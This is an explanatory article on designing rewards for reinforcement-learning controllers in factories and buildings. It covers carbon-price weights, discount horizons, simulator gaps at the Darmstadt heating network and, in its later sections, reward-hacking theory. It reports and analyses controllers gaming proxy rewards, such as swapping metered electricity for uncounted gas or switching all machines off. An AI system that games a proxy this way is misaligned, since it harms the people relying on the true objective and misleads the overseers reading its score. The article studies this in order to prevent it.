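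Raising the carbon price from zero to €100 per tonne changes φ by less than half of the smallest step in the DQN experiment. An engineer who tries round values of φ in the simple formula therefore makes large changes to the implied carbon price without noticing. At these prices, φ = 0.97 implies about €400 per tonne and φ = 0.98 about €135. At φ = 0.99 the implied price is negative, about −€120, so the controller would waste electricity that the company would want to save even if emissions did no harm.

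### Who should set the carbon price

A carbon price is a weight on emissions with a unit, such as euros per tonne. It keeps its meaning when someone changes the maximum in a formula, and managers can compare it between machines. If the reward for one furnace implies a price of €400 per tonne and the reward for another implies €20, the company is paying for expensive reductions at the first furnace while passing up cheap ones at the second. A single price throughout the company would achieve the same total reduction for less money.

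The obvious way to weigh emissions against output is to use the carbon price that the company pays, through a tax or permits. Designers have to be careful not to count this price twice. Power stations that pay for their emissions pass much of the cost on to customers in their electricity bills. If the reward already includes the electricity bill, adding the full carbon price for the same emissions would make the controller save more electricity than the company's costs justify.

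The price a company pays may also be well below the harm its emissions do. Economists call the estimated damage from one more tonne of CO2 the *social cost of carbon*. Published estimates range from tens of dollars to more than a thousand, partly because economists disagree about how much weight to give people who will live a century from now. Measurements inside the factory can't resolve that disagreement. A company that wants to do more than the law requires can set an internal carbon price, but it has to choose a figure from this range and defend it.

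The engineer who writes the reward is poorly placed to make this choice. Engineers can work out how many kilowatt-hours the plant saves per lost part, and the sales department can estimate what a lost part costs. The harm from emissions falls mostly on people outside the company, which is a good reason for governments to set a minimum carbon price. Above that minimum, the decision belongs to managers who answer for both the company's profits and its climate targets. If they leave it to whoever tunes φ, that person will set the company's carbon price without anyone approving it.

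The effect of even an approved carbon price depends on the emission factor it multiplies. If the market-based factor is zero, the price has no effect on the controller, however high it is.

### Compromises that a weighted sum misses

Suppose a plant has three possible policies, each with a score from 0 to 1 for output and another for low emissions:

| | Output | Low emissions | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
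| Full production | 1 | 0 | φ |
| Compromise | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Shutdown | 0 | 1 | 1 − φ |

The compromise scores 0.45 whatever the weight. The scores of the other two options, φ and 1 − φ, add up to one, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more. A controller that maximises the sum will therefore choose full production or shutdown.

The compromise is nevertheless on the *frontier*, the set of policies for which neither output nor emissions can improve without the other getting worse. On a graph of the two scores, all policies with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line. Maximising the sum means moving this line outwards until it touches the last available policy. A policy that sits in a dent between two others is never the last one touched, however finely φ is adjusted.

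Defenders of the weighted sum can reasonably reply that a plant running at full production half the time and shut down the other half averages 0.5 on both scores, which beats the compromise. Some mixture of neighbouring policies beats any policy in a dent in the same way, so the weighted sum seems to miss nothing of value.

Alternating works for carbon dioxide itself, because the gas stays in the atmosphere for so long that it hardly matters whether a plant emits steadily or in alternate weeks. But it can fail for output. A plant that makes 1,000 parts one week and none the next averages 500 a week, but a customer who needs 450 every week will go short unless someone has room to store the extra parts. Alternating also fails if the plant has to meet an hourly limit on local air pollution, or if a furnace takes a day and a lot of fuel to heat up again. Nor can a plant alternate between options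 when it makes a decision only once, such as which furnace to buy.

The DQN results contain dents of this kind. A workstation that leaves everything on two days out of three and uses the policy trained at 0.97 on the third would lose 0.40% of its output and save 2.57% of its energy. The policy trained at 0.99 loses just as much output but saves only 2.46%. The policy trained at 0.98 falls further short, saving 2.72% when a mixture with the same loss would save about 3.5%. Averages are good enough here because changing the control policy overnight costs almost nothing.

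Dents also make weights awkward to tune. If a designer used the simple formula to choose among the seven trained policies, leaving everything on and shutting down, φ would produce the following choices:

| φ | Highest score |
|---|---|
| Above about 0.85 | All machines on |
| About 0.47 to 0.85 | The policy trained at 0.97 |
| About 0.45 to 0.47 | The policy trained at 0.94 |
| Below about 0.45 | All machines off |

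Over most of the range, changing the weight has no effect, but then a small further change takes the workstation from losing about 1% of its output to stopping completely. The steps would be smaller for an algorithm that searched all possible policies instead of these nine, but a designer who tries a few weights and sees no effect still shouldn't conclude that the weight is harmless.

### Is one number enough?

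Researchers disagree about whether a single reward can express several goals. In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh and colleagues proposed that maximising a reward is sufficient to produce intelligence and its associated abilities. For example, a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness would have to learn to tell clean utensils from dirty ones, handle them, and remember where they are to earn more reward, without a separate objective for each skill. This suggests that a factory's conflicting goals need no special treatment, because the designer can put the trade-off into the reward and leave the rest to learning.

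Vamplew, Smith and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022) that an agent should receive a separate number for each goal instead of a single number, or *scalar*. They agree that reward can drive intelligent behaviour, but argue that some preferences can't be expressed as a weighted sum. They also argue that an agent trained on one fixed combination can't easily adapt when people's priorities change, and that an agent pursuing a single number may seriously harm whatever that number leaves out.

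Maximising a weighted sum misses the compromise, but maximising the product of the two scores would select it. The product is 0.45 × 0.45, or about 0.2, for the compromise and zero for both extremes. Taheri Yeganeh and colleagues multiply an output term by an energy term instead of adding them. A product is harder to use in RL, however, because RL adds up rewards step by step, and the product of a week's total output and total savings isn't the sum of the products for each minute. To maximise the weekly product, the controller would need to keep track of both totals and receive its reward only at the end of the week.

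Defenders of scalar reward can also cite a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It shows that if a person's choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions, the person acts as if maximising the average of one number. So if the people running a factory had complete and consistent preferences, one number could represent them. But one of the conditions is that they can already rank any two outcomes. Managers often can't do this until they see the actual options, and a group of owners, customers and regulators may not have a consistent ranking.

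For practical purposes, Vamplew and colleagues therefore have the stronger case. A controller has to select one action, so the goals must be combined somehow, but people don't have to decide how before they know what the plant can do. Loffredo's preferred policy, trained at φ = 0.97, loses less output and saves more energy than the policies trained at 0.95 and 0.96. Nobody could have known that 0.97 was the right weight before seeing these results. However, each value of φ needs its own training run, and a change in the price of electricity or carbon may mean starting again.

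### How designers choose weights in practice

Most designers choose weights by trial and error. The best evidence comes from buildings. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 review by Togashi that found 68 different reward structures across 79 studies, with weights chosen by trial. Zaregarizi and Yavari add, from the same review, that most of these rewards are specific to one problem and rarely work for other building types or climates. In Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues' own heat-pump experiments, energy use was sensitive to the weight mainly within a narrow range.

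Almost every study uses a different reward, so it is hard to tell whether one controller beats another because it learned better or because its designer valued comfort less. *Reinforcement Learning (RL) Meets Urban Climate Modeling* (2025) trained controllers with a weight of 0.1 on energy use and the rest on comfort, then rescored them with higher weights on energy without retraining them. Beyond a certain weight, the default control strategy scored higher than RL, even though neither controller's behaviour had changed.

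The weights can be misleading. For an office-style heating schedule, *Quantifying the Energy Floor* (2026) uses a default reward with weights of 0.2 for comfort, 0.4 for energy cost and 0.4 for carbon emissions. The trained controller had no comfort violations, even though comfort had the smallest weight. The cost and carbon terms also overlap. If the energy price and emission factor are constant, both terms rise and fall with energy use, so energy use in effect has a weight of 0.8.

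In *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the reward multiplies energy use by the grid's carbon intensity and then by 0.001, and adds the result to a temperature term as a penalty. The 0.001 combines a unit conversion with a judgement about importance, and a reader can't separate the two, so the factor doesn't show that comfort matters a thousand times as much as emissions. If energy were measured in watt-hours instead of kilowatt-hours, the factor would have to be 0.000001 to express the same preference.

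Some researchers try to standardise the scaling so that a weight keeps its meaning. *Building2Building* (2026) presents a benchmark with thousands of simulated buildings, too many to tune each weight by hand. Its reward divides each term by a normalising constant so that the terms have similar sizes in every building and one energy weight can serve for all of them. This makes the results easier to compare, but it doesn't make the weight correct, because terms of similar size can differ in importance. For example, dividing by a building's typical consumption makes a kilowatt-hour count for less in a large building than in a small one, even though it does the same harm in both if they are on the same grid.

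Research on carbon-aware scheduling has the same difficulty. In *LLM-Upgraded Graph Reinforcement Learning for Carbon-Aware Job Scheduling in Smart Manufacturing*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a controller to assign jobs to machines that differ in speed and emissions. Its reward combines emissions with the *makespan*, the time until the last job is finished. They first standardised each term by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, which measures how much it typically varies. They then set the weight on emissions, λ (lambda), to 0.5, which the paper describes as making both goals equally important.

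Weighting the two normalised rewards equally makes one standard deviation of makespan count as much as one standard deviation of emissions. In the paper's results for the best competing method, the standard deviation is about 5% of the average for makespan and 24% for emissions. If the rewards varied in similar proportions during training, "equally important" would mean that a schedule 5% longer is as bad as one with 24% more emissions. This trade-off would also change with the mix of machines, since emissions vary more when some machines emit much more than others.

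Yang and colleagues tested values of λ from 0.3 to 0.7 and warn that extreme values may sacrifice one goal for the other. Higher values generally lowered emissions and lengthened the schedule. But the machines' emission rates were random numbers between 1 and a maximum that varied from 2 to 16, with no link to kilograms of CO2, so a factory couldn't use these results to find the λ that matches its carbon price.

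Data-centre researchers have to balance finished computing work against emissions. *DCcluster-Opt* (Guillen-Perez, Naug and colleagues, 2025) provides a simulator that distributes computing jobs among data centres around the world. The reward is a weighted sum of measures such as energy cost, carbon emissions and broken service agreements, and the user sets the weights in a configuration file. This makes the trade-off explicit, but the user still has to find the right weights.

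*Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Carbon-Aware AI Data Centers* (Lee, Prabawa and colleagues, 2026) uses a weight that is easier to interpret. The grid operator in its model minimises the power lost in the lines plus λ times the emissions from generators and from power imported through the substation. Neither term is standardised, so λ is the amount of extra lost power the operator will accept to avoid a kilogram of CO2. At λ = 0 the operator ignores carbon. Someone who knows the cost of lost power can convert any other value of λ into a carbon price and ask whether that price is reasonable.

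## Delayed effects and simulated plants

A controller can learn the wrong behaviour even when its reward uses the right measurements and a carefully chosen carbon price. RL algorithms give less weight to later rewards, and many important effects in a factory are delayed. The controller also usually learns on a simulator, which never matches the plant exactly.

Some delays are physical. A building or water tank takes hours to cool, so a controller that turns the heat down gets the saving at once but the penalty for cold much later. Storage adds another kind of delay. *Optimality of Threshold Policies for Heat Storage Optimization* (2026) models a heat store whose operator must decide how much heat to sell before knowing the next few hours' production and demand. If the store then runs low, the operator must pay a higher price for emergency heat.

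### How far ahead a controller plans

The discount factor γ determines how much these later effects count. A reward of 1 at every step, for ever, has a discounted return of

1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − γ)

Engineers call this number the *planning horizon*, measured in steps. When γ is 0.99, the horizon is 100 steps, so the whole future is worth as much as 100 undiscounted steps. Rewards beyond the horizon still count a little, but one 500 steps away keeps less than 1% of its value.

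How many hours this covers depends on the time between decisions. The learned controller in Darmstadt acts every three minutes, so 100 steps would take five hours. The same γ reaches five times as far in a controller that acts every quarter of an hour:

| Time between decisions | Horizon at γ = 0.99 | Value left in a reward one day later | γ needed for a one-day horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 5 hours | 0.8% | 0.9979 |
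| 5 minutes | 8.3 hours | 5.5% | 0.9965 |
| 10 minutes | 16.7 hours | 24% | 0.9931 |
| 15 minutes | 25 hours | 38% | 0.9896 |

Lademann and colleagues argue that a controller for an industrial heating network should plan far enough ahead to cover at least the daily cycle of electricity prices, and preferably the weekly pattern of factory demand. With three-minute steps, a one-week horizon requires a discount factor γ of about 0.9997.

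Discounting also changes how a controller weighs output against energy. Suppose the controller shortens a machine's warm-up, which saves energy immediately, and inspectors reject the resulting part four hours later. At three-minute steps and γ = 0.99, the lost part counts for only 45% of its value, while the saved energy counts in full. If the company had decided that a part is worth 33 kWh, the controller would act as if it were worth 15 kWh. The designer could correct for this by more than doubling the penalty for a rejected part, but only if the delay were always about four hours.

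Discounting distorts storage decisions even more. Suppose that spending €1 on gas now fills a tank with heat that will save €1.50 in twelve hours. With the same settings, that saving is discounted to 13 cents, so the controller leaves the tank empty. It would fill the tank only if γ were above about 0.998.

Learning becomes harder as γ approaches one, so designers don't simply set it that high. Twelve hours contain 240 three-minute decisions, and the algorithm has to work out which of them affected the final bill, which also depends on the weather, demand and prices. Jacobs, Ghane and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the learning process of deep reinforcement learning agents*, cite an earlier heating experiment in which a higher γ could bring higher rewards but also made training less stable.

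*Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model* (2026) describes one way to connect an action with its delayed effect. A learned model of the building predicts what would happen if the controller held the same setting for several more steps, and the algorithm credits the action with the predicted rewards. The controller can then learn from effects beyond the next step, but any error in the model's predictions makes the credit less accurate.

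### A second discount in an office simulator

The algorithm may not use the discount factor that the designer sets. *The Smart Buildings Control Suite* (Goldfeder, Dean and colleagues, 2025) presents sbsim, an open-source simulator based on data from real buildings, including a two-storey office in Mountain View, California. In *Quantifying the Energy Floor*, Li and Zhang trained controllers on that office for one simulated day in July. The controller chose temperatures for the supply air and hot water every five minutes.

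The learning software used a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, which gives a horizon of 8.3 hours. But sbsim also attached a discount factor of 0.9 to every step, and the software multiplied the two to get 0.891. This shortened the horizon to nine steps, or 46 minutes. A reward one hour away counted for 25% of its value instead of 89%.

With the default reward, removing the second discount raised the daily cost only from $37.18 to $37.41. Li and Zhang also tried the longer horizon with the weight on comfort increased from 0.2 to 0.4. That controller preheated the building aggressively and cost $38.49 a day. The paper reports a 3.6% increase, but relative to $37.18 it is 3.5%. Both the horizon and the comfort weight differ between the $37.18 and $38.49 runs, so the longer horizon may not explain the whole increase. It is still a plausible explanation, because heating rooms early benefits a controller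 only if its horizon is long enough to include the result. A longer horizon makes a controller better at maximising its reward, including any part that is weighted too heavily.

Apart from that run, changing the weights, the horizon or the controller's inputs hardly mattered, and the cost stayed between $37.18 and $37.42. Li and Zhang then tested the simplest policy, leaving both temperatures at their lowest settings all day. It cost $35.51 and met every comfort limit. The weather was mild, at 15 to 20 °C, and the sun and the heat stored in the building kept the rooms warm enough. This also explains how the default controller kept people comfortable despite its small weight on comfort.

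Comfort and energy therefore never conflicted on that day. Any reward that puts some weight on energy or carbon has the same best policy, which is to use the lowest settings, so researchers can't use such a test to learn which weights are better. In July, a comfort weight of 0.05 would look as good as one of 0.4, but in January the lower weight might leave people too cold.

The trained controllers still cost about 5% more to run than this simple policy, and Li and Zhang traced nearly all of the gap to the training data. Before training, the software filled the controller's memory with five days of operation under the building's old schedule, which heated the water to 77 °C during working hours, although the lowest setting was 37 °C. A controller that started with an empty memory cost $35.57 a day. The equipment's minimum power use explains why no design could go below about $35.50, but the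 old data probably explains why so many ended up near $37.

Comparing the default RL controller only with the old schedule would have hidden this. The schedule cost $41.27 a day, and the controller looked successful because it saved 10%, but leaving everything at minimum saved 14%. Li and Zhang recommend that researchers always report the result of the lowest settings. In a factory, the equivalent mistake would be to test a reward on orders that the plant can fill at minimum power. Engineers need a simulated week in which saving energy puts deliveries at risk.

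### When the formula isn't at fault

A controller can behave poorly even when its reward and horizon are right. In *Comparative Evaluation of MILP, MPC, and Reinforcement Learning for Commercial Battery Dispatch*, Hussain, Samar and colleagues (2026) simulated a 200 kWh battery using a year of data from a Portuguese commercial site with solar panels. Electricity cost between 9 and 20 cents per kWh depending on the time of day. The RL controller's reward was the negative of the electricity bill, and γ was 0.999, so a reward one day later kept 91% of its value.

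The controller charged and discharged the battery needlessly, and the site paid more than it would have with no battery. An MPC planner with the same aim achieved 99.2% of the greatest possible saving. Its only forecast was that each day would be like the day before. (The paper's annual energy use is too low to produce the bill that its percentage savings imply, so the ranking is more reliable than the amounts.)

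Hussain and colleagues partly blame the reward, because it had no term for holding stored energy until prices rise, but the MPC objective had no such term either. Minimising the whole bill already rewards a well-timed discharge, if the optimiser can find the right timing. They also suggest too little training and a lack of forecasts, which fit the evidence better. The comparison also favoured MPC because it had an exact model of the battery.

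Jacobs and colleagues show how much training settings can matter when the reward stays the same. They simulated a heating system for 24 flats, in which a controller chose the water temperature every ten minutes. The reward weighted cost at 0.3 and comfort at 0.7. Two of the training schedules raised γ in stages from 0.8 to 0.99 but differed in the *learning rate*, which sets how much each round of training changes the controller's neural network.

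When the learning rate started high and then fell, the flats were short of heat by 1.97 kelvin-hours a day, where one kelvin-hour means being one degree too cold for an hour. When it stayed low throughout, the daily shortfall was 38.6 kelvin-hours, equivalent to being 1.6 degrees too cold around the clock. Heating the flats for the test month cost €331 in the first case and €180 in the second. Both controllers used the same weights, although the results alone might suggest that the second one's designer cared less about comfort. The paper gives only one result for each schedule, so luck may account for part of the difference.

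### The heating network in Darmstadt

The heating network at the ETA Research Factory in Darmstadt is one of the few industrial systems on which researchers have compared a learned controller's results in simulation and in reality. The controller set each of the two combined heat and power units and the boiler to off or to one of two temperatures. It also chose whether to charge the storage tank, discharge it or leave it idle, which made 81 possible combinations in total. The controller received the tank temperatures, current demand and current prices, but no forecasts.

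The reward was a weighted sum of costs (electricity, gas and maintenance) and penalties for temperature deviations, switching equipment on, running a unit for too short a time, and ending a training run early. Lademann and colleagues kept the costs in money and set weights only for the penalties, using the existing rules' behaviour as a guide. This is a sensible starting point because the plant already operates with that balance, but the new controller may inherit the old rules' faults.

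The reward terms listed in the paper do not include carbon dioxide, although the group used it to evaluate the results. The project's published data, *Supplementary Material Real-World Benchmarking of Control Strategies in an Industrial Energy System*, include emission factors, so the group could have added a reward term for emissions.

The simulated test covered 90 days and the real one three days:

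| | Rules, simulated | RL, simulated | Rules, real | RL, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Temperature shortfall (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency | 69.7% | 72.1% | 74.7% | 72.4% |
| Mean running time of the heat and power units (hours) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| CO2 (grams per kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |
| Sum of rewards (higher is better) | −1,839 | −1,345 | −95 | −297 |

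In simulation, RL cut costs by 18% and emissions by 9%. The fall in emissions was a side effect, because the listed reward didn't include emissions, and a change in energy prices could reverse it. RL also cut the mean running time from 15.6 hours to 4.4, so the penalty for switching equipment on was evidently too weak to preserve the long runs that reduce wear. A separate rule enforced the manufacturer's minimum running time of three hours, so the reward didn't have to.

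On the real system, the RL controller cost slightly more to run than the rule-based controller and let the temperature fall much further below its target. Its score fell from about −15 a day in simulation to −99 a day in reality, while the rule-based controller's score fell from −20 to −32. The fall in the rule-based controller's score suggests that the three real days were harder than an average simulated day, but the RL controller's score fell far more. The exact scores are uncertain because the two real runs were short and started from different conditions.

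Both in simulation and in reality, the controller kept the storage tank in constant use, switching frequently between charging and discharging, and never ran the second heat and power unit. The cycling made the network slower to heat up or cool down, which helped keep it stable. The controller could also have used the tank to let the gas units run when electricity was expensive, but it didn't.

Lademann and colleagues attribute this behaviour mainly to a combination of causes. Without forecasts, the controller couldn't anticipate favourable prices. The weights and the delay before savings arrived may have given it too little incentive to reduce long-term costs, and the discount factor gave too little value to later rewards. They didn't test these causes separately. They used an automatic search to choose the discount factor along with other training settings, and don't report its value.

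Adding forecasts would be the easiest change to test, because the electricity market publishes its prices a day ahead. Jacobs and colleagues gave their controllers the next twelve hours of prices, and the best controller for the space-heating system learned to raise the water temperature when electricity was cheap and lower it when electricity was expensive.

### From simulator to plant

The Darmstadt simulator was fairly accurate by the usual measure. Over two days, its electricity and gas totals were within 6% and 5% of the measured values. An earlier paper by the same group, *Framework for the Development and Sim2Real Transfer of Control Strategies*, reported errors of about 13% and 12% over 24 hours.

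However, a simulator can match total gas use and still get the timing wrong. If it burns the correct amount of gas over two days but lets the tank cool too slowly at night, a controller will learn to start the boiler too late. The penalty for cold water depends on the temperature at each moment, which the energy totals don't test. Lademann and colleagues also found that several of the simulator's adjusted parameters ended up at the edge of their permitted ranges, which often means they are compensating for something missing from the model.

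Engineers also tend to check a simulator's accuracy under the old controller. In the earlier Darmstadt tests, the conventional rules ran both the real network and the simulated one. Goldfeder and colleagues likewise replayed the real building's settings in sbsim and found an average temperature error of 0.56 °C over 24 hours. A learned controller operates the plant differently, as the one in Darmstadt did with its constant cycling, and the simulator may be much less accurate under those conditions. Training can make this worse, because a policy may score well precisely where the simulator is too optimistic. A better check would be to run the real plant for a few days with unusual but safe settings and compare the results with the simulator's predictions.

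Goldfeder and colleagues have not yet tested a trained controller in any of their buildings, and this is common. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites a review by Wang and Hong in which only 11% of RL studies included a test in a real building.

A controller trained on a rough simulator can still work well in the real plant. The same survey describes work by Silvestri and colleagues, who trained a controller on a simplified model of a building that stores heat and cold in its structure. In simulation, the controller held the temperature as well as an ideal MPC planner but used 29% more energy. In the real building, it controlled the temperature 68% better than the best set of fixed rules without using more energy. That trial lasted a two-month cooling season, so it is stronger evidence about its building than three days can be about the Darmstadt network.

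## What optimisation does to an imperfect reward

Goodhart's law matters for learned controllers because they try ways of running a plant that nobody considered when choosing the proxy. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a controller raises the proxy in a way that lowers the true objective.

### An electric heater and a gas boiler

Suppose a process needs 100 kWh of heat every hour. An electric heater supplies it, and a gas boiler stands by for emergencies. The controller's reward falls as emissions from metered electricity rise, calculated at 0.15 kg of CO2 per kWh. The reward omits emissions from gas because the boiler hardly ever runs.

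At first the heater uses 110 kWh an hour, because some heat goes to waste. While only the heater runs, using less electricity always reduces CO2 emissions. The boiler is 90% efficient, so it burns 111 kWh of gas to supply 100 kWh of heat. Each kilowatt-hour of gas releases 0.20 kg of CO2.

| | Heat from electricity | Heat from gas | Counted CO2 | Real CO2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 110 kWh | 0 | 16.5 kg | 16.5 kg |
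| No waste | 100 kWh | 0 | 15 kg | 15 kg |
| Half the heat from gas | 50 kWh | 50 kWh | 7.5 kg | 18.6 kg |
| All the heat from gas | 0 | 100 kWh | 0 | 22 kg |

The controller first cuts the waste, which lowers both emissions figures. After that, it can save electricity only by burning gas. Counted emissions then fall from 15 kg to zero while real emissions rise to 22 kg. An engineer who watches only the reward would see the plant's best result so far.

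The accounting boundary causes the harm here, but the harm also depends on the grid's emission factor. Heat from the boiler emits 0.22 kg per kWh, so the switch raises emissions only if the grid's factor is below 0.22. With a factor of 0.4, the same switch would cut emissions from 40 kg to 22 kg. A reward with this flaw could therefore work well on a coal-heavy grid and start doing harm as the grid gets cleaner, even if no one changes the controller.

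### When a proxy is safe to maximise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. A proxy is *hackable* if it ranks some two policies in the opposite order to the true objective. Heating without waste and heating with gas are such a pair. A proxy is *unhackable* if no such pair exists, although it may give equal scores to policies that differ on the true objective. A reward that gives every policy the same score is therefore unhackable but useless.

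Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all policies, a useful proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true objective does. The proof relies on a simple formula for a policy's expected return:

J = sum of R(s, a) × F(s, a) over all states s and actions a

R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and F(s, a) is how often the policy takes that action in that state, with later times discounted. The return is the sum of R(s, a)F(s, a) over all states and actions, so it is linear in the visit counts F. Each reward has a direction in which its return rises fastest. If that direction is north for the true objective and north-east for the proxy, a small step just south of east raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. Such a step exists whenever the two directions differ. Considering only high-scoring policies doesn't rule it out, because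 that set still allows small steps in every direction.

A factory controller usually has a finite list of settings and doesn't choose between them at random, so the proof doesn't apply to it directly. For finite lists of policies, Skalse and colleagues proved that there is always an unhackable proxy that is not constant and ranks the policies differently from the true objective. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. They do if a plant has only two policies, or a single dial that mixes two ways of running. Any reward that distinguishes such policies must rank them in one order or its exact reverse, so a proxy that distinguishes them either matches the true objective's ranking or reverses it.

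Rough figures are safer when there are few policies to compare, because each additional policy is another chance for an inaccurate reward to get the order wrong. Suppose someone adds gas to the heating reward but uses 0.18 kg per kWh of heat instead of 0.22. The reward counts 18 kg for the boiler, 16.5 kg for the old rules and 15 kg for heating without waste, which is the correct order. But if the plant also has an older heater that needs 130 kWh, the reward counts 19.5 kg for it and ranks it below the boiler, even though the boiler actually emits 22 kg.

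A system with few actions can still have many policies. The car-parts workstation has seven actions. Even if its controller looked only at the buffer, which has 11 levels, there would be 7¹¹, or almost two billion, ways to assign an action to each level. The theorem guarantees that some imperfect proxy is safe for that set of policies, but the designer's proxy may not be.

The same paper uses the example of a cleaning robot to show when leaving something out of a reward is harmless. Three rooms matter equally, and the robot can clean any combination of them. Rewarding it for two of the rooms is safe, but rewarding it only for the attic is not, because cleaning the attic alone then scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though cleaning two rooms is better. More generally, an omission is harmless if everything omitted can never outweigh the smallest difference in the proxy reward.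 In a plant that adjusts its power use continuously, these differences can be arbitrarily small, so almost any omission could matter.

These results rule out a guarantee against hacking, but they don't show how often hacking happens. Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition also counts pairs in which a good policy gets a low score, and an optimiser is unlikely to settle on a low-scoring policy.

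### Goals that the reward leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a reward that covers only some of the attributes of the world that people value. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually requires less of another. The paper proves that if optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value, because anything above the minimum uses resources that could raise the reward.

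Loffredo's energy-only agents did this to output when they switched off all six machines.

A second theorem gives conditions under which there is no limit to how badly off people can end up. Changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. A factory seldom meets the second condition. Output can't fall below zero, and the boiler can't usefully supply more heat than the process needs, so the worst outcome in the heating example is about 7 kg of extra CO2 per hour. Physical limits restrict the damage, though it may still be large if the omitted attribute is the condition of an expensive machine.

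The model also assumes that every attribute competes for the same resources. This is often false at first, because a wasteful plant can save energy without giving anything up until the waste is gone. The theorems assume that the optimiser eventually reaches the best score, but many controllers fall well short of it. Poor training can therefore hide a flaw in the reward until someone installs a better algorithm.

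Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest holding the omitted attributes constant. If the plant keeps gas use at its present level, every kilowatt-hour of electricity saved is a real saving again. But the plant cannot improve an attribute while holding it constant, and someone has to know which attributes to hold.

They also show that people can keep gaining if they regularly rewrite the reward to cover what currently matters most. This works only if the plant changes slowly between reviews and the optimiser never reduces an omitted attribute without getting anything in return. If the optimiser might do that, the only safe choice in the model is to switch it off immediately. A controller that acts every three minutes makes 14,400 decisions in a 30-day month, so a monthly review may come too late.

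### Why performance rises before it falls

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically why an imperfect reward often works at first. In the space of visit counts, the possible policies form a solid with flat faces. An optimiser moves through the solid in the direction of the proxy until it reaches a face, then slides along that face. If the optimiser starts inside the solid and the angle between the proxy and the true objective is less than 90°, the first stretch improves both. The slide may then make the true objective worse.

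The heating example follows the same pattern. The controller reduces electricity use until it reaches the constraint that the process needs 100 kWh of heat. It can then reduce electricity use further only by replacing it with gas, and real emissions start to rise. Factories have many such constraints, including power limits, buffer capacities and permitted temperatures.

Karwowski and colleagues measured how common this pattern is in 30,400 tests on small artificial problems, such as grid mazes and randomly generated decision problems. They drew the true rewards at random and blended each one with a second random reward to create proxies of varying accuracy. In 19.3% of the tests, the true reward rose and then fell as optimisation of the proxy got stronger. Engineers don't choose rewards at random, so this percentage is a poor guide to how often the pattern occurs in factories, but the tests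 show that it can occur without an unusual plant or a problem designed to cause it. The drop was less severe for agents with a low discount factor, which gives less weight to future rewards. A low discount factor may therefore protect a plant from a bad reward but also make the controller worse at managing storage.

Their remedy is to stop early. The rule needs an upper bound θ (theta) on the angle between the proxy and the true objective. Training should stop when

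gain in proxy ÷ change in visit counts < sin θ × fastest possible rate of gain

(The paper's pseudocode prints this inequality the wrong way round, but its corollary has it right.)

The rule works in the heating example if electricity and gas use stand in for visit counts. The angle between counted and real emissions is 56°, and its sine is 0.83. While the controller is cutting waste, the proxy improves at the fastest possible rate, so training continues. Along the wall, the rate drops to 0.71 of the maximum, which is below 0.83, so training stops at 15 kg, the lowest real emissions in the table. If the grid's factor were 0.4, the angle would be 29° and its sine 0.49, so the rule would correctly allow the switch to gas.

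But an engineer who believed that the angle was at most 40° would use a threshold of 0.64, and the controller would continue to 22 kg. The angle depends on what is missing from the reward, and an engineer who knew that gas was missing could add it to the reward. In practice, estimating the angle would mean measuring the true objective under a sample of policies, which may be expensive.

The rule prevented every drop in the experiments, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the problem. This is because it stops as soon as *any* true objective within the angle might get worse, even if the actual one would have kept improving.

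### More capable controllers

In 2022, before most of this theory existed, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested how hacking depends on an agent's abilities. They used four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting COVID restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing an Atari game. They wrote nine flawed rewards of three kinds, all of which have counterparts in a factory:

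| Flaw | Example from traffic | Example from a factory |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Too low a carbon price |
| Wrong concept | Average speed instead of travel time | Energy use instead of emissions |
| Wrong scope | Speed measured only near a junction | Electricity metered but not gas |

With five of the nine rewards, true performance fell as the agents got more capable, and in four of these cases it fell suddenly. When the traffic reward used average speed, small neural networks let a car merge onto the motorway, which slowed the other vehicles slightly. Larger networks learned to stop the car on the slip road permanently. Average speed rose because most vehicles were already on the motorway, but the average journey took much longer because some people never arrived.

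The true objective in the traffic task included a penalty for acceleration, partly to limit carbon emissions. One proxy reward made this penalty too small, but true performance didn't fall. A wrong weight on carbon therefore doesn't always do harm. This fits the workstation results, where a wide range of weights led to the same policy.

Correlation was a poor warning of reward hacking, because proxy and true reward still had a strong positive correlation in most of the tasks even when hacking occurred. Pan and colleagues also tried three automatic detectors that compared each new policy with a trusted one. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one of the five test problems, where guessing scores 50%.

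Like larger networks, finer control over a car's acceleration lowered the true reward, while the proxy stayed about the same. This suggests that a plant with a few coarse settings is safer than one with continuous control, but it isn't safe if one of those settings is itself the loophole, as the workstation's "all machines off" was.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

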